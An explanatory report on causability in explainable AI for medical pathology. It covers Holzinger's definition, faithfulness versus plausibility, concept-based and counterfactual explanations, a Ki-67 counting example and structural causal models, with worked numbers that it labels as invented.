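# Causability: whether explanations of AI help people decide correctly

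## What causability means and how it differs from explainability

Causability is the extent to which an explanation of an AI system's output gives the person who receives it the causal understanding their task requires. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues introduced the term in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019) to distinguish it from explainability, which is a technical property of a system. An explainable system can show which parts of its input or model contributed to an output, but it can still leave its users without the understanding they need.

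A pathologist might be reviewing a liver biopsy for which an AI program has proposed a diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis, in which alcohol has made the liver fatty and inflamed. A heatmap over the tissue is red where the image contributed most to the program's output, in this case on a cluster of swollen cells near the centre of a lobule. She has to decide whether to sign the diagnosis. The swollen cells favour signing, because a colleague would have pointed to them too. But the heatmap shows only location. The program may have responded to the swelling, the shade of the stain or an artefact of the slide scanner, and the same patch would be red in each case.

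Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe one such mistake, in which an X-ray system for pneumonia learned to recognise the signature of an emergency-room device because pneumonia was more common among the patients there. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, mention a melanoma classifier whose predictions correlated with surgeons' marks on the skin. They add that in pathology the confounding variable may be invisible, such as the patient's age, the date of the slide or the scanner.

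A human colleague explains differently. Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to justify a diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis. He gave about a dozen observations, including fatty change in roughly 30% of the tissue, ballooned liver cells with clumps of protein inside them (Mallory-Denk bodies), and white blood cells surrounding most of the ballooned cells. He weighed these findings using a causal model of liver disease that he had acquired through training and experience.

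### Learned models and their explanations

The program has no such list. It is a learned model, meaning a mathematical function that a training algorithm has adjusted until its outputs fit a large set of labelled images. The function often has millions of parameters, and it captures correlations whether or not they reflect a cause. People can read some learned models directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression. Nobody can read a deep neural network that way, so developers use a post-hoc explanation, a calculation run after the model has given its output to estimate what the output depended on. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model, such as a linear one, that imitates the complex model for inputs close to a single case. The user sees the simple model's weights, which describe the complex model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

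Explanations come in several formats. Feature attribution assigns each input variable a score for its contribution to the output. When the variables are pixels, the scores form an image called a saliency map or heatmap. A concept explanation scores concepts the expert already uses, such as the area of the cell nuclei or the presence of dividing cells. A prototype is a typical example of the class the model chose, either a real training image or a synthetic one. A counterfactual explanation shows a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output. The pathologist receives any of these through an explanation interface, which is the screen, text or dialogue that presents the explanation and, in the better designs, lets her question it. According to *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*, the interfaces of prostate and bladder pathology tools provide heatmap overlays,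 ranked image patches that open in the context of the whole slide, and cues to the model's confidence. Plass and colleagues advise caution with saliency maps in particular. Different techniques often produce different maps for the same image, and a pathologist can seldom tell which technique produced hers or where its approximation fails.

### The definition and its source in usability

Holzinger and colleagues defined causability in 2019 by how far an explanation of a statement brings a human expert to a specified level of causal understanding. The explanation should do this effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction, and the context of use has to be specified too. The definition follows that of usability in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with an explanation in place of the product and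 causal understanding in place of the user's goal. They acknowledge the connection, writing that usability measures the quality of use and that causability should measure the quality of explanations.

| | Usability, in ISO | Causability, in Holzinger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | a system, product or service | an explanation of a statement |
| Person | specified users | a human expert |
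| Aim | specified goals | a specified level of causal understanding |
| Effectiveness | accuracy and completeness in reaching the goals | an adequate level of detail |
| Efficiency | resources used, relative to results | a minimum of time and effort |
| Satisfaction | the user's responses meet needs and expectations | how satisfactory the explanation was for making the decision |
| Context of use | users, goals and tasks, resources, environment | the same phrase, without a gloss |

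The "statement" is whatever needs explaining, here the proposed diagnosis. Holzinger and colleagues have in mind the kind of explanation that one physician gives another in a medical report. They set aside the explanation a teacher gives a student, and scientific explanation in the strict sense. The standard is therefore an explanation between colleagues, which can assume a great deal of shared knowledge.

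The "level" of causal understanding comes from Judea Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, who sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y when one observes x, as in "What does this feature on the slide indicate about disease?" Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y if somebody brings x about, given circumstances z, as in "If the doctor recommends this treatment, will the patient recover?" The "do" means that x is set rather than just observed. A counterfactual, P(y_x | x', y'), is the probability that y would have occurred had x happened, given that x' and y' actually happened, as in "Was it the treatment that cured this patient?" Holzinger and colleagues want measures of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction for each level, but they do not specify which level a given task needs. Evaluators therefore have to specify the level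 before they evaluate an explanation, and evaluations that specify different levels measure different things.

"Causal understanding" is also ambiguous in a more troublesome way, because it can mean understanding the patient's disease or understanding the program. The sample questions all concern the disease and the patient, but the pathologist with the heatmap also wants to know what in the image led to the program's output. The answers can differ. *Beyond black boxes*, an article on drug safety, describes a hypothetical model whose top predictors of an adverse reaction are advanced age and the number of drugs a patient takes. That may be an accurate account of the model even if both variables only stand in for something that nobody measured. It is also usually easier to experiment on the model than on the patient, since one can blank out the red patch and run the model again. Boge and Mosig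 point out that one could in theory test a counterfactual explanation by altering the real object and checking whether its true class changes, but no one can give a patient different tissue to find out.

To decide whether to sign, the pathologist needs to know both what feature the program responded to and whether that feature indicates steatohepatitis.

### The formal picture of 2020

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, put the distinction between explainability and causability into symbols. A statement s, from a human or a machine, is a function

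s = f(r, k, c)

where r stands for representations of some unobserved fact, k for the knowledge that the human or machine already has, and c for context. For the program, r is the array of pixels, k is what training has left in the algorithm, and c is the technical environment in which it runs. For the pathologist, r is the tissue as she sees it, k is her explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge, and c is the physical setting in which she decides. The pathologist's diagnosis in the 2019 paper ends with a question, whether the patient has a history of alcohol abuse. No pixel contains that question. It comes from k.

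The ground truth here is the actual, unobserved condition of the liver, the correct answer against which one would score a decision. Humans have one model of it, m_h, and the machine has another, m_m. Ideally, the two models would be the same, and the statements s_h and s_m would be identical and agree with the ground truth. But as Holzinger and colleagues concede, the ground truth is not always well defined, especially in diagnosis. The two models also differ, since m_h often rests on causal mechanisms and m_m typically on correlation, similarity and distance.

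Explainability concerns the machine's side alone. It highlights the parts of r_m and m_m that mattered to the output and makes no reference to m_h. Causability cannot do without m_h, because understanding takes place in the user's terms. When a human explains a human statement the reference is automatic. For a machine's statement there are two ways to supply it: either the machine's own model is causal, which is rarely so, or somebody defines a mapping between m_m and m_h. (The 2020 text in fact writes m_h where it asks for a causal model, and then remarks that most machine-learning algorithms do not have one. This looks like a slip for m_m.)

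A mapping would connect a pattern inside the network with a human concept such as "ballooned liver cells". Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, compares making such a mapping to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. He cites a partial success at a cancer centre in Toronto, which trained a network on 840,000 tiles of pathology images. The network reduced each tile to 512 numbers, some of which correlated with structures that pathologists describe. He adds that a mapping is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because whether a person understands an explanation also depends on their prior knowledge and expectations.

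The function f has no stated form, and no formula gives a value for causability. The symbols are still useful for keeping the terms distinct. For instance, they make it clear that s_h = s_m does not imply m_h = m_m. A radiologist and the X-ray system with the emergency-room shortcut could reach the same conclusion about a patient in entirely different ways.

### Causality, faithfulness, plausibility and trust

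Causability is easily confused with several related terms, including causality. Causality is a relation between events, such as smoking and lung cancer, that holds whether or not anyone explains it. For this reason, the review *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) sets causability aside as a different subject.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a model with a second component that has learned to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations will sound right, but they may have no connection with how the model reached its output. They think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction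 that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong output, because it shows what actually determined the output, including any mistakes. An explanation can also be plausible "regardless of whether the model was correct" (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020). Plausibility depends on the reader too. Herrewijnen and colleagues give an example in which technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning underneath it.

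Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers can't check faithfulness by asking people, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When the pathologist agrees with the red patch, her agreement is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. The usual tests work on the model instead. In an erasure test, researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as most relevant and see whether the output changes. In another test, they replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it explained nothing about the model, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from earlier work on saliency methods.

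All such tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature, none of them reliable: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Because every explanation is an approximation and loses information, they also expect that one can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness is even harder to test when language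 models explain themselves in prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next, that a missing comma can change an answer, and that a model may still name a text's sentiment after the experimenter has removed every word that expresses one.

Trust, finally, is an attitude of the user that may or may not be warranted. Explanations can raise people's confidence in an AI's output without making their judgments more accurate, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*.

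Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system in which nearly all of these diverge. It classifies texts and displays a heatmap over the words. The heatmap highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of heatmap plausible and the second kind odd, so they accept the correct outputs, question the wrong ones, and do better at their task than they would without the heatmap. Their trust is well calibrated, but the heatmap is wholly unfaithful because the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output. Anyone who believed it would be wrong about why the system answered as it did. The explanation therefore has zero causability, or less, even though it improves decisions. Better decisions alone don't prove that users have understood why the system produced its output.

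Conversely, suppose the liver program bases its diagnosis on a scanner artefact, and a faithful heatmap highlights the empty margin of the slide. A pathologist would not find this a convincing reason to diagnose steatohepatitis, but she would learn what the program had responded to and know not to rely on its diagnosis.

Causability therefore seems to require faithfulness, at least as far as the user wants to understand the program. The explanation can still leave some things out. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes that, for users who must act rather than verify a computation, designers omit algorithmic detail and accept "reduced completeness rather than reduced correctness". Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise hold that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical to act on. They call the missing quality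 actionability, the capacity of an explanation to support informed decisions and effective action. It is similar to causability but does not require causal understanding. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they relax this requirement of faithfulness and suggest treating a language model's explanation as an argument to weigh, not as a report of its reasoning. If the program writes that the slide contains Mallory-Denk bodies, the pathologist can look for them, and it hardly matters whether they influenced the program's output. This is reasonable when the user can check the argument independently, but otherwise she still needs a faithful report.

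### What the definition leaves unsettled

The founding paper defines causability inconsistently. Its abstract calls causability "a property of a person", in contrast to explainability as a property of a system, but also says that it encompasses measurements of the quality of explanations. The paper later proposes it as a measure of an interface's usability. In 2021, Holzinger still uses the term both ways, as a property of human intelligence and as a way to measure the quality of heatmaps. Causability cannot literally be a property of a person, because the same pathologist on the same afternoon may learn a great deal from one explanation and nothing from another. It cannot be a property of the explanation either, because a concept score for "ballooned liver cells" is informative to her but opaque to a bank clerk.

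Causability derives from usability, which ISO describes as an outcome of using a product, not an attribute of the product, although the product's attributes can contribute to it. If we read causability the same way, it belongs to an explanation, a user and a context of use together, so a causability score for a heatmap means little unless we know who looked at it and for what purpose. On this reading, the change from "a human expert" in the 2019 paper to "a user" in the 2020 paper only widens the range of people to whom the measure can apply.

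The other difficulty is that the definition of causability does not require the user to decide correctly. In the 2020 account, agreement with the ground truth is the overall goal but not part of the definition. The definition also borrows the term "effectiveness" from usability, where ISO uses it to mean accuracy and completeness. Holzinger and colleagues instead describe it as an adequate level of detail, which a false explanation can also have.

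Restoring accuracy would solve only half the problem, because the definition makes causal understanding the user's goal. Accuracy would therefore guarantee a correct understanding but not a correct decision. A pathologist may see exactly why the program proposed steatohepatitis, agree that its reasons are good, and still be wrong about the patient because the biopsy missed the diseased part of the liver. She may also sign a correct diagnosis without knowing how the program arrived at it. Plass and colleagues come closer to what a clinic would want when they write that explainability should let the pathologist make an informed decision on whether to rely on the system, particularly when she and the system disagree. But they describe causability as "cause identifiability", which again covers only understanding.

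### Rival usages

Other authors use the word differently. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review of counterfactual methods, repeats the 2019 definition but focuses on the algorithm. It argues that current methods compute correlations between features and predictions, and that explanations need causal methods instead. This is a requirement for m_m, and meeting it would not by itself show that any user understood the explanation.

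For Holzinger and colleagues, the explanation comes first and causability measures what it achieves. Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, reverses this order. In his study of how people regard automatic news recommendations, causability is an antecedent of explainability. He uses the term for the extent to which users can understand the explanations, which in his results gives them "emotional confidence". Shin's concept also concerns perceived understanding, and people can think they understand when they do not. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* gives both versions within a few sentences, first defining causability as Holzinger does and then describing it as a prerequisite for effective explainability.

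A third group treats causability as a property of the explanation's text. Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, surveyed published criteria for explanations and found Holzinger's definition and another, which defines causability as how explicit an explanation makes the causal relationships between inputs and predictions. In their own questionnaire, an explanation has causability if it gives the reasons for the condition being explained, such as a late pizza or a slow parking fine. They count causability as part of fidelity, along with completeness and soundness, and comprehensibility as part of interpretability. When they gave a language model more information about the business process, their 49 respondents rated its explanations higher on fidelity and lower on interpretability. Under this scheme, an explanation's causability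 can rise while people understand it less, which would be close to a contradiction under the 2019 definition.

Looser definitions are also common. *Beyond black boxes* defines causability as the user's ability to "understand and trust" an explanation. This makes trust part of the definition, even though it may have no basis. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* defines causability as whether and how far humans can understand an explanation, which leaves out causes.

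From here on, this report uses causability in its 2019 sense and, as ISO does with usability, ties it to a given user in a given context of use. It is a property of an explanation. The causal understanding must be accurate, and it covers why the system produced its output and, as far as the task requires, whether that reason bears on the truth of the matter. Whether the user then decides correctly is a separate question that can be answered only by comparing the decision with the ground truth.

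## Fitting an explanation to the expert and the task

### What a pathologist's explanation contains

The pathologist who explained his diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis to Holzinger and colleagues listed twelve findings. A heatmap could have pointed to only some of them, such as the swollen cells and the fat droplets, which have a location on the slide. But he began with a remark about the sample as a whole, noting that it contained ten portal fields he could assess. Portal fields are the islands of tissue that carry the liver's vessels and bile ducts. He considers ten to fifteen per slide optimal, so a colleague learns from this remark that there was enough tissue to judge.

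Several other findings were of normal tissue. The lobules had kept their architecture, the liver cells lay in regular plates one cell thick, and the layer of cells bordering the portal fields was intact. Such findings count against other diseases, and a colleague who suspected cirrhosis would drop the idea on hearing that the architecture was preserved. A heatmap can colour normal tissue, but the reader cannot learn from the colour that the tissue is normal or which rival diagnosis it excludes. Nor does a heatmap show amounts and relations, such as how much of the tissue was fatty or which cells the white blood cells surrounded. The pathologist found iron deposits only because he had a second slide with a different stain.

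Holzinger and colleagues also asked him how he approaches liver biopsies in general. He described a long checklist that starts with specimen size and stain quality, moves on to the architecture at low magnification, and ends with individual cells and their nuclei. Each item has its own possible values. The bile ducts, for instance, may be absent, elongated, inflamed or scarred. Holzinger and colleagues write that all these features contribute to a diagnosis with different weights and causal relations. Because of the causal relations, the twelve findings are not independent. Alcohol damages liver cells, the damaged cells swell, white blood cells gather around them, and scar tissue follows, so someone who knows the mechanism expects these findings together.

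The paper does not record the weights, and the pathologist might not have been able to state them. The paper's introduction warns that experts often cannot explain their decisions. He gave his colleagues findings they could check and left them to supply the causal model from their own training.

### From the network to the expert's concepts

To give a pathologist something comparable, developers first have to find out which parts of the image or the network influenced the output. Many pathology programs cut a slide into tiles, compute a weighted combination of the tiles, and display the weights as an attention map. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* tested these maps by altering patches of tissue and running the models again, and found that they often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction. It is therefore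 safer to select parts by changing them and watching the output than by picking the tiles with the largest weights.

A map that correctly shows where the evidence is can also be uninformative. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALE* that if a program classifies a colon slide as free of cancer, the evidence may be spread over the whole slide, and a map of it would highlight everything. The pathologist needs to know what the program detected, in terms she already uses.

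*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) shows how such a translation can work for prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the architecture of its glands, assigning tumour regions to Gleason patterns 3, 4 or 5. A large pretrained network turns each patch of tissue, about 32 micrometres across, into 1,536 numbers that a pathologist cannot interpret. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expresses these numbers as 2,048 features. It is trained to keep only a few features active at a time, and about 48 are active in a typical patch. To name the features, the researchers used tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which look like sieves. They trained the system to predict, from a small set of features, what fraction of the three pathologists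 had marked each patch. They named 69 features after six structures.

A feature's name reflects only a correlation between the feature and the readers' outlines, so the researchers also tested whether the grading network relied on the named features. They set the features for a given pattern to zero and ran the network again. This removed between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that pattern, more than removing any of 20 random sets of unnamed features of the same size and activity did. In one region, removing the cribriform features lowered the probability of pattern 4 by 0.61.

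This is good evidence that the names describe something the network uses, but they also omit a lot. At the low end, about half of the predictions stay the same without the named features, and 1,979 of the 2,048 features that the grading network takes as input have no name. Three further structures were too rare in the readers' outlines to model reliably. The features for two of the six named structures also largely coincide with those for a third, because the structures tend to occur together. A pathologist who sees "cribriform glands" on the screen is therefore given a true reason for the grade, but it may not be the main one.

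Other medical images also seem to allow short lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten sparse features recovered 87.8% of a model's performance on later tasks. However, a language model judged whether the features matched recognisable concepts, which is a weaker check than the agreement of three pathologists.

Once the program's reasons are in the expert's vocabulary, she can ask about them. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that a system that promotes causability must compute its explanations as counterfactuals and supplement them with domain knowledge and semantic annotations of the features. Holzinger gives two sample questions, "why are the cells smaller and closer together" and "what if the cells are slightly bigger". Qin and colleagues have built a system that answers questions like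 the second with pictures. It takes a concept that an autoencoder has found in pathology images, strengthens that concept in the numerical description of selected tiles, and uses an image generator to draw tissue to match the new description. The original program then classifies the edited slide. If its output changes from "normal" to "tumour", the pathologist can compare the two images and see, for example, that the glands have become disorganised and their openings narrower.

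The amount of editing needed varied widely. For colon cancer, changing about 6% of the tiles took the probability of "tumour" close to 1. For head-and-neck cancer, the program switched to "caused by human papillomavirus" (HPV) only after the system had edited half of the tiles. In a blinded review, six pathologists preferred the tissue in these images to that of competing methods in 91.7% of comparisons. The images are therefore plausible, but the program may have responded to something other than the change the pathologist noticed, because an image generator may alter other details at the same time, and the program is sensitive to all of them.

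Finally, the expert may want to correct the program. *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a 2025 German white paper by Samek and Schmid, reproduces a loop in which an expert checks first whether a prediction is right and then whether its explanation is right. If either is wrong, she corrects it, her correction and similar examples are added to the dataset, and the developers retrain the model. The loop therefore treats a right answer for a wrong reason as an error, which matters when a model relies on a shortcut such as the emergency-room device in the pneumonia X-rays.

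Samek and Schmid also warn that corrections take up the expert's time and that careless mistakes add noise. An unfaithful explanation is worse, because it can lead the expert to correct a fault that does not exist. Suppose a heatmap wrongly highlights the empty margin of a liver slide. The pathologist tells the program to ignore the margin, which it was already doing, and whatever did influence the output stays unchanged.

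### The Ki-67 count

These steps are easiest to follow in a task where the output is a simple count. Ki-67 is a protein in the nuclei of cells preparing to divide. A laboratory stains the tissue for it, and the pathologist reports the Ki-67 index, the percentage of tumour nuclei that have taken up the stain. The index indicates how fast a tumour is growing, and doctors use it to diagnose various cancers and predict their course.

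Plass and colleagues say that a program for this task should display every tumour nucleus it has found on the slide, marked as positive or negative, and compute the index as the percentage of positive nuclei in the chosen region. The pathologist can then click on any nucleus that the program has misclassified. She already uses the term "positive tumour nucleus", so she knows what the marks mean. Because the index is calculated directly from the marks, nobody has to estimate how much each one contributed, and the explanation is faithful in a way that a heatmap over the same slide would not be.

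The effect of a correction depends on its kind. In this invented example, the program has found 200 tumour nuclei and marked 39 as positive. Each row below the first applies one correction to that starting point.

| Correction (all counts invented) | Positive nuclei | Tumour nuclei | Ki-67 index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39 | 200 | 19.5% |
| A nucleus marked negative is positive | 40 | 200 | 20.0% |
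| A nucleus marked positive does not belong to a tumour cell | 38 | 199 | 19.1% |
| The program missed a positive tumour nucleus | 40 | 201 | 19.9% |

If the clinic treated tumours differently at an index of 20% or higher (an invented threshold), only the first of these corrections would change the patient's treatment. With 2,000 nuclei instead of 200, the same click would move the index by only 0.05 percentage points. The pathologist can therefore see from the display whether the program has made a mistake and whether the mistake matters, though a single mistake usually will not.

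Repeated mistakes are more serious. Suppose the program misses faint staining and marks twelve pale positive nuclei as negative. The correct index is 51 out of 200, or 25.5%, but a pathologist who corrects only one of the twelve will report 20.0%. Plass and colleagues also describe overlays that show where a model is uncertain, which could direct her to the pale nuclei first. But her corrections change only this patient's index. The program will miss faint staining on the next slide too, unless somebody collects the corrections and retrains it.

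The display does not explain why the program called a particular nucleus negative. A neural network made that classification, and how it reached the result is obscure, as it is with neural networks generally. The pathologist can do without that explanation because she can look at the nucleus herself, but she can also misread it. In *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification*, three pathologists agreed with one another well but imperfectly, and the program agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another. When a nucleus is borderline, her correction may replace the program's classification with one that another pathologist would disagree with.

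The Ki-67 program is an unusually favourable case because its output is by definition a count of things that an expert can see. No such formula connects the twelve liver findings with steatohepatitis. Gleason grading lies in between. In the system of Zafeiriou and colleagues, a network assigns patches to patterns, and a fixed rule then combines the most extensive pattern with the highest of the others to give the grade. One biopsy had 10,473 patches of pattern 5 and 1,530 of pattern 4, which gives a Gleason score of 5 + 4. A pathologist can check by hand how the patterns were combined, but not how the network assigned the patches.

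### What caused the output and what caused the disease

An explanation of the program's output can be complete without containing anything about what causes the tumour to grow. The stained nuclei cause the output, but they are only a sign of the growth that the doctor wants to stop. Bleaching the stain out of the slide would reduce the Ki-67 index to zero without affecting the tumour.

Pearl's three levels of causal question apply to both subjects. In the liver case, one could ask:

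| Level | About the program | About the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association (seeing) | Does the program usually propose steatohepatitis when a slide contains swollen cells? | Do patients with swollen liver cells usually have steatohepatitis? |
| Intervention (doing) | If we blank out the swollen cells, will the program's score fall? | If the patient stops drinking, will the inflammation subside? |
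| Counterfactual (looking back) | Would the program have proposed this diagnosis if these cells had been of normal size? | Would this patient have fallen ill if he had never drunk? |

*Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports Pearl's view that current machine learning can handle questions of association, but that questions of intervention require knowledge of the world beyond the data, and counterfactual questions require an understanding of cause and effect. This is true of the questions about the patient. But the questions about the program can be answered even if the model has learned only correlations, because anyone with access can edit the slide and run the program again. Counterfactual questions about the program also have definite answers, since it is a fixed function and one can submit the same slide with only the cells changed.

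Patient data show only which things happened together. A correlational model summarises those data, and many different causal explanations can fit the same summary. The HPV experiment by Qin and colleagues shows how changing a model's input differs from intervening on a patient. They edited tissue images until the program switched from "no virus" to "virus", which revealed the tissue patterns the program associates with HPV. In a patient, the virus changes the tissue, and changing the tissue would not cause an infection. Qin and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "counterfactual" to mean changes to a model's input, not in Pearl's sense, but most pathologists would probably not guess this from the edited image.

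Holzinger's sample questions also mix the two subjects. "What if the cells are slightly bigger" is about how the program would respond, but "why are the cells smaller and closer together" is, read literally, about the tissue, so no analysis of the program can answer it.

Sometimes a program draws attention to a feature whose role in the disease nobody knows. Plass and colleagues describe a network that predicted survival in colorectal cancer. When experts examined the tissue it associated with high risk, they noticed small groups of tumour cells close to fat cells. The sensible next step is to test in other groups of patients whether this feature is associated with shorter survival. If it is, doctors can use it for prognosis without knowing whether the fat helps the tumour to spread or aggressive tumours simply reach the fat sooner. Anyone developing a treatment would need to know which explanation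 is right.

The decision therefore determines how much causal knowledge of the disease an explanation has to convey. To sign a diagnosis, the pathologist needs the feature to be reliably associated with the disease in her own laboratory. Choosing a treatment requires knowing what an intervention would do. Causal knowledge also helps with the diagnosis, though less directly, because it gives her reason to expect an association to last. If the laboratory buys a new scanner, for example, swollen cells will still indicate liver damage, but an artefact of the old scanner will not.

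### Structural causal models and multi-modal graphs

The remedy that Holzinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 was to build causal models into AI. Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler*, set out the mathematics. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable,

X_r := f_r(X_pa(r), U_r)

where X_pa(r) stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_r, and U_r for everything else that affects it. An intervention replaces the equation of a variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone.

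They recall a well-known pneumonia system whose use would have increased the number of deaths. It had learned from hospital records that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The reason was that hospitals gave asthmatics with pneumonia more intensive care. With invented numbers, let A be 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for the rest, let T be 1 for intensive care, and let Y be a severity score after a week, where higher is worse:

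T := A

Y := 20 + 10A − 18T + U

Here U averages zero. Asthma adds 10 points, and intensive care takes away 18. Since every asthmatic gets intensive care and nobody else does, asthmatics in the records average 12 and other patients average 20. A correlational model given only A and Y will predict both averages correctly. If a doctor asks the model what would change if the patient did not have asthma, it returns a score 8 points higher. That accurately describes the model, but a doctor who took it as advice would send asthmatics home.

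In the structural model, by contrast, setting T to 0 for asthmatics raises their average to 30. The model can also handle a single patient, in three steps that Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose an asthmatic received intensive care and scored 15, while the model predicts 12. Abduction attributes the difference to what was peculiar to her, so her U must be 3. Action sets T to 0, removing intensive care. Prediction recomputes the score with the same U, which gives 20 + 10 + 3 = 33, far worse than her actual score.

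A doctor would want to know this, but the numbers 10 and −18 did not come from the records. Asthma and intensive care always occur together there, so the data determine only their combined effect of −8. A model in which asthma subtracts 8 points and intensive care has no effect fits the records just as well, but it would predict a low risk of 12 points for asthmatics without intensive care. Choosing between the two models requires knowledge about asthma or an experiment.

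Holzinger and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that a causal model covering all the factors behind an outcome is typically missing. The calculation also assumes that the U terms are independent of one another, meaning that no hidden factor influences two variables at once. Such factors are common in observational medical data, and causal inference from those data is infeasible without prior knowledge of the field. A structural causal model is thus a precise way to use existing causal knowledge, but it can hardly replace that knowledge. If the model is wrong, its answers will look as certain as those from a correct model.

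With a suitable interface, people can at least inspect the assumptions. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes a tool in which users build a causal graph, view it, and use it to explore what-if questions. Three expert users called the tool comprehensive, and one thought the interactive graph alone should allow non-experts to understand the model. These first impressions of the interface do not establish that anyone's graph was correct or that anyone made better decisions with the tool.

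A slightly different proposal in the 2019 paper is to write down a structural causal model of human decision-making and map its features onto the network. This model would describe how the pathologist reasons. It would help with translation by supplying the weights and relations he left unstated, but it would also contain his mistakes about the liver.

A heatmap also covers only one slide, a limitation that multi-modal graphs address. Holzinger suggests combining images with genetic data, laboratory values and the patient's history, and arranging counterfactuals in a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are combinations of them. One could derive a simple decision tree from this graph for the expert to study and amend. In the liver case, the explanation could include the iron stain and the alcohol history alongside the swollen cells, which would bring it much closer to the pathologist's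 own. It would still not be causal, because Holzinger expects the first version of the graph to come purely from data, and an edge derived from data shows only that two things occur together. The expert may add causal knowledge when she amends the graph, and the graph's quality would then depend on what she adds.

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) find in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* that current explanation methods still largely lack causal structure. For now, it is more realistic to explain the output faithfully and leave the causes of the disease to the expert, provided the interface makes clear that it is explaining only the output.

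### What operators, engineers and auditors need

The pathologist is an operator in that she acts on single outputs. An engineer needs an explanation of the same program to find out why it misses faint staining, and an auditor needs one to judge whether hospitals should use it at all. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) draws a related distinction between clinicians, developers and patients. It also separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model.

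Samek and Schmid describe the users as fictional characters. Kofi, a hospital specialist who knows little about AI, works under time pressure. He wants explanations that he can grasp quickly and that let him both act on a suggestion and question it. Kathrin, who designs models, compares the results of several explanation methods, even where they contradict one another, and traces errors back to parts of the network or the dataset. Akira, who certifies AI systems against a catalogue of criteria, needs explanations of the data, the model and the outputs, as well as test results for the explanation method.

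Zhang and colleagues go further and derive research tasks from such needs. They start with the user's ultimate goal, work out which other properties it presupposes, and then ask which of those properties researchers can already define, implement and measure. For a person overseeing a system in operation, the goal is to reject malicious inputs and correct errors in time. They find that techniques conflict here, because most of the required properties rely on feature attribution, while concept-based explanations are better suited to guiding action. Auditing has no such time pressure but extends across organisations and over long periods, so they envisage structured reports that give the evidence, assumptions and limitations for each claim about the system. They acknowledge that these analyses rest on expert judgement and that others are possible. No experiment has shown that users do better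 with explanations designed in this way.

The table below combines these frameworks with the needs that Plass and colleagues describe for pathology. The frameworks contain little about ground truth and the consequences of error, so those rows and the rough time spans are based on the nature of the tasks.

| | Operator | Engineer | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to be made | Accept, correct or reject this output | What to repair, and whether the repair has worked | Whether the system is acceptable for its intended use |
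| Scope | One case | The whole system, often by way of groups of failed cases | The whole system, including its data and documentation |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Access to ground truth | Seldom at the moment of decision, though some operators can check parts of the output by eye | Labelled test data, with whatever errors the labels contain | Test results and incident records, often from the developer |
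| Cost of error | Harm in one case, such as a wrong treatment | A fault that recurs in every similar case | Approval of an unsafe system, or rejection of a useful one |
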